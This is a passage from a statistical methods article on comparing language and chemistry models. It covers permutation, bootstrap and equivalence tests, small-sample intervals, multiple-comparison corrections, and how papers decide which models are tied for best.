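With hundreds of items, there are too many arrangements to list. Chandrahas's library lists all the sign patterns for up to 12 items and draws random ones for larger sets. If it draws m, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). His example compares nine language models on 14,042 exam questions. All five significant gaps between neighbouring models have a p-value of 0.0036 after correction for 36 comparisons, which is 36 times 0.0001, the minimum with 9,999 random draws. One of those gaps is 6.2 points, nearly 12 standard errors, so its true p-value is far smaller.

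### When only the spread differs

The permutation test can give a small p-value when two methods have equal means but different spreads. Suppose that one method always scores exactly 74, another scatters symmetrically around 74, and each has five runs. The permutation test of means is significant at the 5 per cent level in two situations:

- All five scattered scores fall on the same side of 74.
- Exactly one falls on the other side, and it is the closest of the five to 74.

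Each of the two situations occurs in one experiment out of 16, so the test finds a difference 12.5 per cent of the time. Welch's test would do so 5 per cent of the time if the scattered scores were normal.

Unequal group sizes make the problem worse. With 15 runs of the constant method and three of the scattered one, there are 816 ways to assign three of the 18 scores to the scattered method. In a quarter of experiments, all three scattered scores fall on the same side of 74, so the observed labelling is the most extreme of the 816 and p is 0.001.

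In these examples, the permutation test is right to reject its null hypothesis that the distributions are the same, but that doesn't show that their means differ. With many runs, shuffling the labels and using Welch's t as the statistic, instead of the raw difference in means, corrects the problem. With five runs of a steady method and five of an erratic one, Welch's ordinary test is usually the better choice for comparing means.

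### Bootstrap tests

The bootstrap test's null hypothesis is only that the two methods have equal means. The test subtracts each method's mean from its scores, so that both sets average zero but keep their own spread and shape. It then draws five scores from each set with replacement, calculates the gap between their means, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these gaps at least as large as the observed one. For paired data, the test centers and resamples the paired differences instead.

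However, the test is only approximate, because it treats the observed scores as the whole population. For A and B it gives a p-value of about 0.03, the lowest of all the unpaired tests. Resampling five scores understates the variance by a fifth, which reduces the standard error of the gap from 0.50 to 0.45. The test's cut-off is also too low, at close to the normal 1.96 standard errors instead of the t-test's 2.31. If both methods' scores are normal with equal spreads, these two errors raise the false-positive rate to about 12 per cent. Colas and colleagues found a rate of about 10 per cent with five real runs per group.

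### Keeping weeks together

Unlike seeds, the test items have a time order. A test that flips the sign of each item's loss difference separately assumes that the differences are independent. In the running example, where the within-week correlation is 0.2, its false positive rate would be about the same as the 24 per cent for the paired t-test on items. A signed-rank test on items has the same problem.

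The remedy is to flip the signs of all items in a week together, which preserves the correlation within the week. The difference between A and B has a non-zero total in ten weeks, which gives 1,024 sign patterns. In 918 of them, the weekly totals add up to two or more items in either direction, so p is 0.90. Flipping items one by one gives 0.82. Neither result is close to significance because the gap is only two items.

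If neighbouring weeks are also related, the blocks have to be longer, and the smallest possible p-value rises. With five blocks of four weeks, it is 0.0625, so the test would not be significant at the 5 per cent level even if A led B by 20 points in every block. The t-test on the five block averages can reach a lower p-value, but it assumes that the averages are roughly normal.

Related items need the same treatment even if they have no dates. Talkhan and colleagues resampled whole groups of molecules with the same core structure, because molecules within a group are not independent. Their test sets had 65 to 420 molecules and even fewer groups, so the bootstrap intervals for the smallest sets may be too narrow.

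### Normal-theory intervals on small test sets

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the normal approximation works on small test sets. The central limit theorem (CLT) is the usual justification for intervals of the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They advise against such intervals with fewer than a few hundred items.

In their basic simulation, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 right-or-wrong answers), or 80,000 data sets in all. They measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true accuracy. Coverage of the 95 per cent normal intervals was 92.5 per cent with 100 answers and lower with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also had less than 95 per cent coverage.

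The worst failures occur when accuracy is near 0 or 100 per cent. If a model answers all ten of a week's items correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the normal interval contains only 100 per cent. A model with a true accuracy of 98 per cent would answer every item correctly on two-thirds of 20-item tests, and each time the interval would miss the true value. The bootstrap interval also has zero width in these cases, because resampling only correct answers produces only correct answers.

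For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives. One is the Wilson interval, which for an observed accuracy p̂ on N items, with z = 1.96, is

[p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

The 95 per cent Wilson interval includes every accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy rather than from the observed score. For ten right answers out of ten, the interval runs from 72 to 100 per cent.

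The other alternative is a Bayesian interval, which treats all accuracies as equally plausible before the test. After k right answers out of N, the accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + N − k, and the interval covers the middle 95 per cent of that distribution. For ten out of ten, it runs from 71.5 to 99.8 per cent. In the simulations, both methods had close to the right coverage at all sample sizes. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an older "exact" method, was generally wider than necessary.

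For A's run with 149 right answers out of 200, the normal interval (68.5 to 80.5 per cent) and the Wilson interval (68.0 to 80.0 per cent) are nearly the same. Neither accounts for the correlation between items in the same week, which is a much larger problem.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated groups of related questions. With little data, confidence intervals based on clustered standard errors still had the wrong coverage. Only a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy gave intervals with the right coverage. This is another reason to use a t cut-off based on the number of weeks, as the test on weekly averages does, instead of 1.96.

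They found the same weakness in normal intervals for the difference between two models, whether or not the analysis paired the models' answers. For unpaired comparisons, using a t cut-off improved coverage, but the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide when there were very few items. They recommend Bayesian intervals for both kinds of comparison.

### Why the paired t-test still works

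Arawjo (2026) reached a seemingly more favourable conclusion in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for AI evaluations. Its choices are based on simulations with up to 100 items. The simulated scores include right-or-wrong answers, continuous scores from 0 to 1 and ratings from 1 to 5. Many distributions are deliberately awkward, with scores concentrated at one end or split between two extremes.

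The table gives the average false-positive rates of five paired tests at the 5 per cent level. The last column shows how often each test detected small to moderate true differences in continuous scores.

| Paired test | Right-or-wrong answers | Continuous scores | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Power, continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 2.8% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 54% |
| Signed-rank | 2.7% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 54% |
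| Sign-flip | 1.0% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 54% |
| Sign | 1.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 44% |
| Bootstrap | 2.9% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 58% |

The paired t-test and the signed-rank test both controlled false positives well. The highest false-positive rate for either test in any synthetic scenario was 9.7 per cent, but each scenario had only 300 simulated experiments. With so many scenarios, a few rates that high could occur by chance even if the true rate were 5 per cent. The bootstrap had more power on continuous scores but also produced more false positives.

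Arawjo's results on intervals for a single accuracy agree with those of Bowyer and colleagues. Over 12 true pass rates from 2 to 98 per cent, coverage averaged 82.6 per cent for the normal interval and 95.3 per cent for the Wilson interval.

The two papers' results on comparisons are also consistent, because a false-positive rate concerns only equally good models, while an interval's coverage also has to hold when one model is better. Equally good models are equally likely to win each disagreement, so the differences are symmetric around zero and their mean quickly approaches a normal distribution. On right-or-wrong items, a better model may win nearly all of a small number of disagreements, which skews the distribution of the gap.

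In one of Arawjo's scenarios, one model passes and the other fails on 8 per cent of items, and the reverse never happens. A 20-item test has a 19 per cent chance of showing no disagreement. When that happens, every difference is zero, so the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero and misses the true gap of eight points. This lowers coverage but can't add a false positive, because the models do differ. Across all the paired right-or-wrong data, the bootstrap interval had only 78 per cent coverage but wrongly excluded zero just 2.3 per cent of the time.

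An appendix by Bowyer and colleagues supports this explanation. When two models were equally accurate, the paired normal interval covered the true difference about as often as the Bayesian interval, but the Bayesian interval became clearly more reliable as the gap between the models grew.

The paired t-test on items is reasonable for judging whether two models differ, but with few items its interval should not be the only evidence of how much they differ. For right-or-wrong items, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each model's favour before applying the normal formula. If the models agree on all 20 items of a test, the interval runs from about −13 to 13 points. In Arawjo's simulations, the interval's lowest coverage was 91.7 per cent, against 89.0 per cent for the Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues.

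The false-positive rates assume that items are independent. For the tests on real benchmark results, Arawjo simulated equally good models by randomly swapping the two models' scores on each item, which makes the scores exchangeable by construction. This is a fair check on the effect of awkward distributions, but it doesn't test what happens when ten related items arrive in the same week.

### Almost stochastic order

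Comparing two methods by a single number, such as a mean or a probability of winning, can hide conflicting evidence. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *deep-significance*, repeat an example from Rotem Dror and colleagues, who compared two optimisers, Adam and RMSprop, on part-of-speech tagging. Over thousands of runs, Adam had the higher mean and minimum scores, while RMSprop had the higher median and maximum.

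Dror and colleagues proposed a test in 2019 that compares whole distributions. Let F⁻¹(t) be the score below which a share t of method A's runs fall, and G⁻¹(t) the same for method B. A is stochastically larger than B if F⁻¹(t) ≥ G⁻¹(t) for every t, meaning that A's worst runs beat B's worst, its median beats B's median, and so on. Real methods often break this rule somewhere. Almost stochastic order allows some violation and measures it with the ratio

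ε = ∫_V (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt / ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt

where V is the set of t at which A's score is lower than B's. The ratio is 0 if A is better throughout and 1 if B is.

With five scores per method, calculating ε means sorting both lists and comparing them line by line. A beats B by one point on every line, so ε is 0. Against C, A leads by 3.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.0 points on the first four lines and trails by 0.5 on the last, because C has the best single run. Here ε is 0.25/32, or about 0.008, so in this sample A almost dominates C.

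A test based on the sample ratio has the null hypothesis that the true ratio is at least some threshold τ, which must be 0.5 or lower. The test resamples the scores to estimate an upper limit for the ratio, and it rejects this hypothesis in favor of A only if that limit is below τ. Ulmer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.2. With five runs per method, the upper limit comes from resampling only five scores per method, a weakness the bootstrap test shares.

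In the paper's simulations, the test had no more false positives than the t-test, the permutation test, the bootstrap and the rank tests, but it missed more real differences. The paper nevertheless calls the test "statistically powerful". Compared with five runs per method, ten runs make the estimate of the ratio only 1.41 times as precise, and 15 runs make it only 1.73 times as precise. A team with only three or five runs will therefore learn little from the test.

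*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that, with more than two methods, it is also hard to choose a single threshold that gives a consistent ranking. It avoids the threshold by computing one violation ratio for each model against all the others and comparing those ratios.

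## Deciding which models are tied for best

The usual rule is to test every other method against the one with the highest mean score and count any with a p-value above 0.05 as tied with it. In the running example, that means three Welch tests against A.

| Method | Mean | Gap to A | p | 95% interval for the gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 73.5 | 1.0 | 0.08 | −0.2 to 2.2 | tied |
| C | 72.5 | 2.0 | 0.15 | −1.1 to 5.1 | tied |
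| D | 73.0 | 1.5 | 0.009 | 0.5 to 2.5 | worse |

C, with the lowest mean of the four, counts as tied with A, while D does not.

### Faults in the rule

The rule treats the lack of a significant difference as equality, which is misleading here. According to the intervals, C could be five points worse than A, while D is unlikely to be more than 2.5 points worse. A reader who takes "tied" to mean "about as good" would prefer C to D, but the scores don't support that choice.

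C is tied for best only because its scores vary so much. If they had varied as little as B's, the same two-point gap would have given t = 4.0 and p = 0.004. The rule therefore favors unstable methods, even though instability is a drawback for anyone who has to train them. High variance in the top method also leads to more ties. If C's scores had averaged 76.0 with the same spread, C would have come first and the rule would have called all four methods tied, including D, three points behind (p = 0.054).

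Ties under this rule also aren't transitive, so the methods marked as tied can't be treated as equally good. B is tied with A, and D does not differ significantly from B (p = 0.27), yet D is significantly worse than A.

Another fault is that the team chose A as the reference because its score was high. The highest-scoring of four equally good methods has usually been lucky. If each mean has a standard error of 0.35 points, as A's does, the top mean will be 0.36 points above its true value on average. The t-test doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that the team picked the two methods without looking at their scores.

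Running several tests makes this worse. With four methods there are six possible pairs, and the team tests only the three that include the leader. But if all pairs have the same standard error, a significant difference between any two methods means that the highest- and lowest-scoring methods also differ significantly. Testing the leader against the rest therefore gives the same chance of at least one false positive as testing all six pairs. That chance is about 20 per cent for four equally good methods with many repeats, and over 60 per cent for ten.

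Mandujano Reyes (2026) found nearly the same figure by simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. He generated scores for four equally good models on 400 shared questions and ran all six paired tests. At least one test was significant in 19.2 per cent of 2,000 simulated experiments.

### Overlapping error bars

Some papers use a looser rule and call two methods tied if their error bars overlap. *Multitask finetuning and acceleration of chemical pretrained models* (Adrian, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with a time split. It tests KERMT, a neural network pretrained on 11 million molecules, on data from the drug company Merck. The data set covers 30 properties and about 800,000 compounds, and the most recent 20 per cent form the test set. The main table reports five of the properties and puts the best models in bold, "including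 those with overlapping error bars".

The meaning of this rule depends on what the bars show and how many runs they summarise. Adrian and colleagues define theirs as one standard deviation over four runs, which combine two random choices of validation data with two random initialisations. If two methods have the same standard deviation, their bars separate when the means differ by more than two standard deviations. Unlike the t-test's threshold, this one does not depend on the number of runs.

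| Repeats per method | Smallest significant gap in a t-test, in standard deviations | p-value when the bars just touch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.30 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.0003 |

With three repeats, the error bars can be separate even when the difference is not significant. With four or more repeats and equal spreads, the bars can overlap even when the difference is significant, so treating overlap as a tie produces more ties than a t-test would. If one method has almost all the variation, separate bars are weaker evidence of a difference, and the p-value with four repeats can be as high as 0.14.

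The KERMT table contains such a case for the fraction of a drug that stays unbound in human plasma, scored by the squared correlation between predictions and measurements. The multitask version of KERMT, which predicts all the properties at once, scored 0.666 ± 0.025, and a version of Chemprop trained on that property alone scored 0.625 ± 0.019. The bars overlap by 0.003, so the two count as tied, but Welch's test on these figures gives p = 0.04.

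On another property, how long a drug stays in a rat's body, KERMT tied for best only because the leader's scores varied so much. KPGT, another pretrained network, led with 0.128 ± 0.037, and KERMT scored a quarter lower, at 0.096 ± 0.014. If KPGT's scores had varied as little as KERMT's, the error bars would not have overlapped. Adrian and colleagues count this tie when they describe multitask KERMT as best or tied for best on all five properties.

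For the full set of 30 properties, a model instead counts as "statistically better" if its mean is above the upper error limit of the others, so the gap needs to be only one error bar. With equal spreads and four runs, a gap of one standard deviation has a p-value of 0.21. According to the methods section, plots of differences use standard errors instead, and a gap of one standard error has a p-value of 0.51. KERMT was "better" on 18 of the 30 properties by this rule, and some of those results could easily be due to chance.

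Other differences are clear under any rule. For the rate at which drugs cross a layer of cells, multitask KERMT scored 0.712 and multitask Chemprop 0.657, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.014. Even so, the four runs may provide less information than four independent runs would, because pairs of runs share the same validation data.

### Correcting for several tests

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a group of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5 per cent by comparing each p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Holm's correction keeps the same limit and can detect more differences. It sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts only the earlier ones as significant. Holm's correction works however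 the tests are related, as long as each p-value is valid by itself.

The number of tests should include all the pairs that could have been compared. A became the reference because it scored highest, so there are six tests and the cut-off is 0.05/6 = 0.0083. The smallest p-value in a comparison with A is 0.0094, for D. This is above the cut-off, so D is tied with A. If the team had named A as its reference before seeing any scores, there would be three tests, the cut-off would be 0.05/3 = 0.017, and D would not be tied.

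A similar change happened with real language models. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and paired their answers by question. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly without correction, and three did after Holm's correction. Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored highest, with 29.1 per cent. Without correction, two models are tied with it. Holm's correction adds a third, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, whose uncorrected p-value was 0.009. A Bonferroni correction adds a fourth when a statistical model fitted to all the scores together is used to calculate a slightly different standard error. The fourth model's p-value was then 0.0034, just above the cut-off of 0.0033.

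Holm's correction also changed which methods tied for best in the study of 11 methods on 22 drug-property data sets. Fredsgaard and colleagues corrected for all 55 pairs and found no significant difference between the leading ensemble and the other four, although the last of the four was two ranks behind on average. Their test gives the difference between two average ranks a standard error of √(k(k + 1)/(6N)) for k methods and N data sets, which is 1 here. A gap of two ranks therefore has an uncorrected p-value of 0.046, and the usual rule would exclude that ensemble. After Holm's correction, the p-value is 1.0. Fredsgaard and colleagues say that such a result "does not establish equal performance" and means only that the data do not rule the method out as best.

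Tukey's test deals with the choice of leader directly. Its cut-off comes from the distribution of the range, the gap between the highest and lowest of k means when all the methods are equally good. Two methods differ significantly if their means are further apart than

q × √(MSE/n)

where MSE is the variance within methods, averaged over all of them, and n is the number of repeats. For four methods with five repeats each, q is 4.05. In the running example the MSE is 1.94 and the threshold is 2.5 points, so all four methods are tied.

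C's scatter causes most of these ties. It accounts for four-fifths of the pooled variance, which the test applies to every pair, including A and D. Without C, the threshold would fall to 1.2 points and D would no longer be tied with A. Adding a method with widely varying scores can therefore make two more consistent methods look tied. The Games–Howell test, a version of Tukey's that uses each pair's own variances, is a better choice for these data. It gives p = 0.04 for A and D even with C included.

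Tukey's test is exact when every method has the same number of repeats and the errors are independent and normal with equal variance. Mandujano Reyes warns that it is only approximate for unbalanced data or for models with separate effects for groups of questions. Ash and colleagues account for shared data splits, which lowers the threshold. They prefer Tukey's test to Bonferroni's because it has more power when all pairs are of interest, and they call it a "license to fish" because it accounts for every comparison a researcher might make. They also recommend applying it to all the methods originally compared, even if a paper shows only a few.

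Holm's and Tukey's procedures both support claims that some methods are worse than others, with at most a 5 per cent risk that any of those claims is wrong. Neither supports a positive claim about the remaining methods, such as that they perform equally well.

### Comparisons with the best

Tukey's test compares every pair, but a team that wants to know which method is best doesn't need to know whether C differs from D. Hsu's procedure, published in 1984, tests for each method whether it is worse than the best of the others. These tests are one-sided and there are fewer of them, so the threshold is lower:

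H = d × √(2 × MSE/n)

Here d is the cut-off for the largest of k − 1 related one-sided comparisons. Any method whose mean is more than H below the highest mean is ruled out as the best.

In the example, d is 2.23 and H is 1.96 points. C is 2.0 points behind, so it is narrowly excluded, while B and D are kept. This reverses the Welch result, which kept C and excluded D. Hsu's procedure uses one threshold for all methods, so it never excludes a method and keeps another with a lower mean. But it assumes equal spreads, and C's mean is much less certain than the pooled variance implies, so the case for excluding C is weak.

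The remaining methods are guaranteed to include at least one of the truly best with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Fredsgaard and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not extend to including all of the best methods. For example, with four equally good methods and many repeats, Hsu's procedure keeps any particular one 95 per cent of the time, but it drops at least one of the four in about one experiment in six.

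Fredsgaard and colleagues applied Hsu's procedure to each data set. On many data sets it left LightGBM, the method based on decision trees, as the only candidate for best, but on many others it ruled LightGBM out. The ensemble with the best average rank won on fewer data sets than LightGBM but remained a candidate on more. Someone choosing a method for one known task would read these results differently from someone who needs a single method for many tasks.

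They applied the procedure 44 times, once for each combination of data set and measure, with a 5 per cent error rate each time. Even if every assumption held, about two of the 44 sets of methods tied for best could be missing the best method.

### The model confidence set

The usual forms of these procedures don't allow for test items that arrive in date order. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) presents a procedure that does. It uses each model's loss in every period and, like the Diebold–Mariano test, requires the loss differences to be stationary.

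The procedure starts with all the models and removes them one at a time:

1. For every pair, it divides the mean loss difference by its standard error, and takes the largest absolute value as the test statistic.
2. It uses a bootstrap to find how large that statistic would usually be if all the models in the set were equally good.
3. If the observed value is larger than the cut-off, it removes the model with the worst result against any rival and returns to the first step with those that remain.
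4. At the first non-significant result it stops, and the remaining models form the confidence set.

In the third step, the comparison that makes the test significant also identifies the model to drop. An overall F-test would not be enough for this step, because it can be significant when no single pair of models differs significantly, and then it does not show which model to remove.

In long series, the set contains all of the best models with a probability of at least 95 per cent, which is a stronger guarantee than Hsu's. Repeating the test does not raise the error rate because, with enough data, the procedure removes all the inferior models before any of the best. Once only the best models remain, the next test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, which would remove one of them. If that test is non-significant, the procedure ends.

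Each model also gets a p-value, which is the largest p-value from any test up to and including the one that would remove it. In an example by Hansen and colleagues, the first eight tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.25. At the 5 per cent level, the procedure removes four models and stops at the fifth test. The sixth model therefore stays in the set, even though its own test has a p-value of 0.04. Its p-value in the confidence set is 0.07, from the fifth test. A model's p-value in the confidence set is not the probability that the model is the best.

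The size of the set depends on how informative the data are. Hansen and colleagues applied the procedure to forecasts of US inflation from an earlier study. Only a few forecasting models remained in a period when inflation was volatile, but the data from a later, calmer period did much less to separate the models. A forecast that repeated the previous month's inflation rate dropped out in both periods. Hansen and colleagues consider it a strength that uninformative data give a large set, but it is a strength only if readers understand that a model can be in the set because the test was weak.

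For A and B alone, the procedure amounts to a Diebold–Mariano test. The weekly loss differences gave p = 0.79, so both stay in the set of models tied for best. To include C and D, the team would need their weekly losses too. The procedure's guarantee holds for long series, and twenty weeks is short. The result would apply only to the trained models tested, not to versions retrained with new seeds.

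### Equivalence tests

To claim that two methods are about equally good, a team has to test that claim directly. An equivalence test starts from a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin, in either direction. The team runs two one-sided t-tests, one against each end of the range from minus the margin to plus the margin, and declares the methods equivalent if both are significant at the 5 per cent level. This is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that range.

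Suppose the team had decided before training that a gap of less than 2.5 points (five items in 200) would not affect its choice.

| Comparison | 90% interval for A's lead | Significantly different? | Equivalent within 2.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 to 1.9 | no | yes |
| A and C | −0.4 to 4.4 | no | no |
| A and D | 0.7 to 2.3 | yes | yes |

D is significantly worse than A but also equivalent to it, because the data show that its disadvantage is real and smaller than the team cares about. C is neither significantly worse than A nor equivalent to it, so that comparison is unresolved. Under the usual rule, C was tied with A and D was worse, but under the equivalence test D qualifies as tied and C does not. Noise makes it harder for a method to pass an equivalence test.

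The team must fix the margin before it sees the scores, because choosing the margin afterwards would let it choose which models count as equivalent. With a margin of two points, only B would be equivalent to A, but with a margin of 4.5 points, all three would be.

The margin also has to be on a measure that reflects how the models will be used. Ash and colleagues give the example of two versions of Chemprop that predict how well compounds dissolve. The versions' mean errors differed significantly, but only by 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, or about 5 per cent in concentration. Yet when the models were used to pick out compounds that dissolve well enough for an oral drug, the multitask version found 8 percentage points fewer of them. Someone who set a margin on the mean error could have judged the two versions equivalent and missed this difference.

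These equivalence results are about retraining on the same 200 items. For new items, the weekly analysis gave A's lead over B a standard error of 3.7 points and a 90 per cent interval from −5.4 to 7.4. The team could call A and B equivalent only with a margin of about 7.5 points, which is too wide for most purposes.

The procedures support different claims, and in the example they also produce different groups.

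| Procedure | Grouped with A | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean and uncorrected Welch tests | B, C | None about the group as a whole |
| Holm's correction, six Welch tests | B, C, D | Any method marked worse really is worse |
| Tukey's test | B, C, D | The same, if the spreads are equal |
| Hsu's procedure | B, D | The group includes at least one best method, if the spreads are equal |
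| Model confidence set, weekly losses of A and B only | B | The group includes every best method, if the series is long and stable |
| Equivalence tests, margin of 2.5 points | B, D | Each method is within 2.5 points of A |

### Counting wins across benchmarks

Papers that cover many benchmarks often count how many times each model ties for best. *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* introduces CheMeleon, a network pretrained to predict standard chemical descriptors, and compares it with six other models. On each benchmark, it counts a "win" for every model tied for best by Tukey's test. On 28 benchmarks from the Polaris collection, CheMeleon had a win rate of 75 per cent, followed by a network called minimol with 71 per cent and random forest with 68 per cent.

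These rates add up to more than 100% because several models can win the same benchmark. The seven models had 94 wins in total, an average of more than three per benchmark, and on some benchmarks all seven won. A benchmark that every model wins provides no evidence about which is better. CheMeleon had 21 wins, minimol 20 and random forest 19.

A comparison in the CheMeleon paper suggests that win rates also rise when the data are less informative. On 30 further data sets, the paper counts wins on the whole test set and on a harder subset, the molecules for which a small change in structure causes a large change in activity. Every model had more wins on the subset. Random forest went from 15 to 20, minimol from 12 to 20 and CheMeleon from 29 to 30. It is unlikely that every model was better at the harder task. The scores probably varied more between runs because there were fewer molecules,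 so Tukey's test found fewer significant differences. CheMeleon's "perfect win rate" on the subset means that it was never significantly worse than the best model.

Ash and colleagues recommend a plot that shows the best method in blue, significantly worse methods in red and the rest in grey. They describe the grey methods as "equivalent" to the best. The CheMeleon paper uses the same colours and describes the grey models as "not practically different". Tukey's test supports neither description, because it doesn't use a margin to define which differences are small enough to ignore. It would be accurate to describe the grey methods as "not separated from the best".

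*Probabilistic Contrastive Pretraining for Multi-task ADME Property Prediction* (Xue, Veccham and colleagues, 2026) reports the two kinds of win in separate columns, which is more informative. The paper's model, Contrastive KERMT, adds a training objective to KERMT. The paper compares it with KERMT and three other networks on three collections of drug properties, one of which, ExpansionRX, has a time split. The comparisons use Tukey's test on five seeds for two collections and on four runs for the third.

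| Collection | Properties | Contrastive KERMT: best | KERMT: best | Contrastive KERMT: best or not separated | KERMT: best or not separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biogen | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| ExpansionRX | 9 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| ChEMBL-MT | 25 | 14 | 1 | 24 | 23 |

Contrastive KERMT has far more best scores than KERMT, but the two models are almost level when ties for best are counted. Counting best scores ignores noise, while counting ties includes KERMT whenever the test could not distinguish it from the best model. On ChEMBL-MT, the four runs combine two test folds with two seeds, and the analysis treats differences between the folds as noise. Pairing the runs by fold might have separated more of the models.

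The size of the improvement is easier to interpret than either count, but here it depends on which results were significant. The abstract reports gains over KERMT of 7.6, 9.9 and 9.5 per cent on the three collections. Xue and colleagues state that these averages include only the properties on which an unpaired t-test found a significant difference, which were two of four, three of nine and eight of 25. Averaging only significant gains exaggerates the typical gain, for the same reason that significant results from weak tests exaggerate the true difference. The figures also come from a different version of the model for each collection, in each case one with the lowest average error on that collection.

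In the appendix, the average error over all the properties improves by 5 to 6 per cent on each collection. Part of that improvement comes from a change to the network's final layers, which also helped the original KERMT. When both models have the new layers, the improvement is 3.3 per cent on Biogen, 4.3 per cent on ExpansionRX and 3.9 per cent on ChEMBL-MT.
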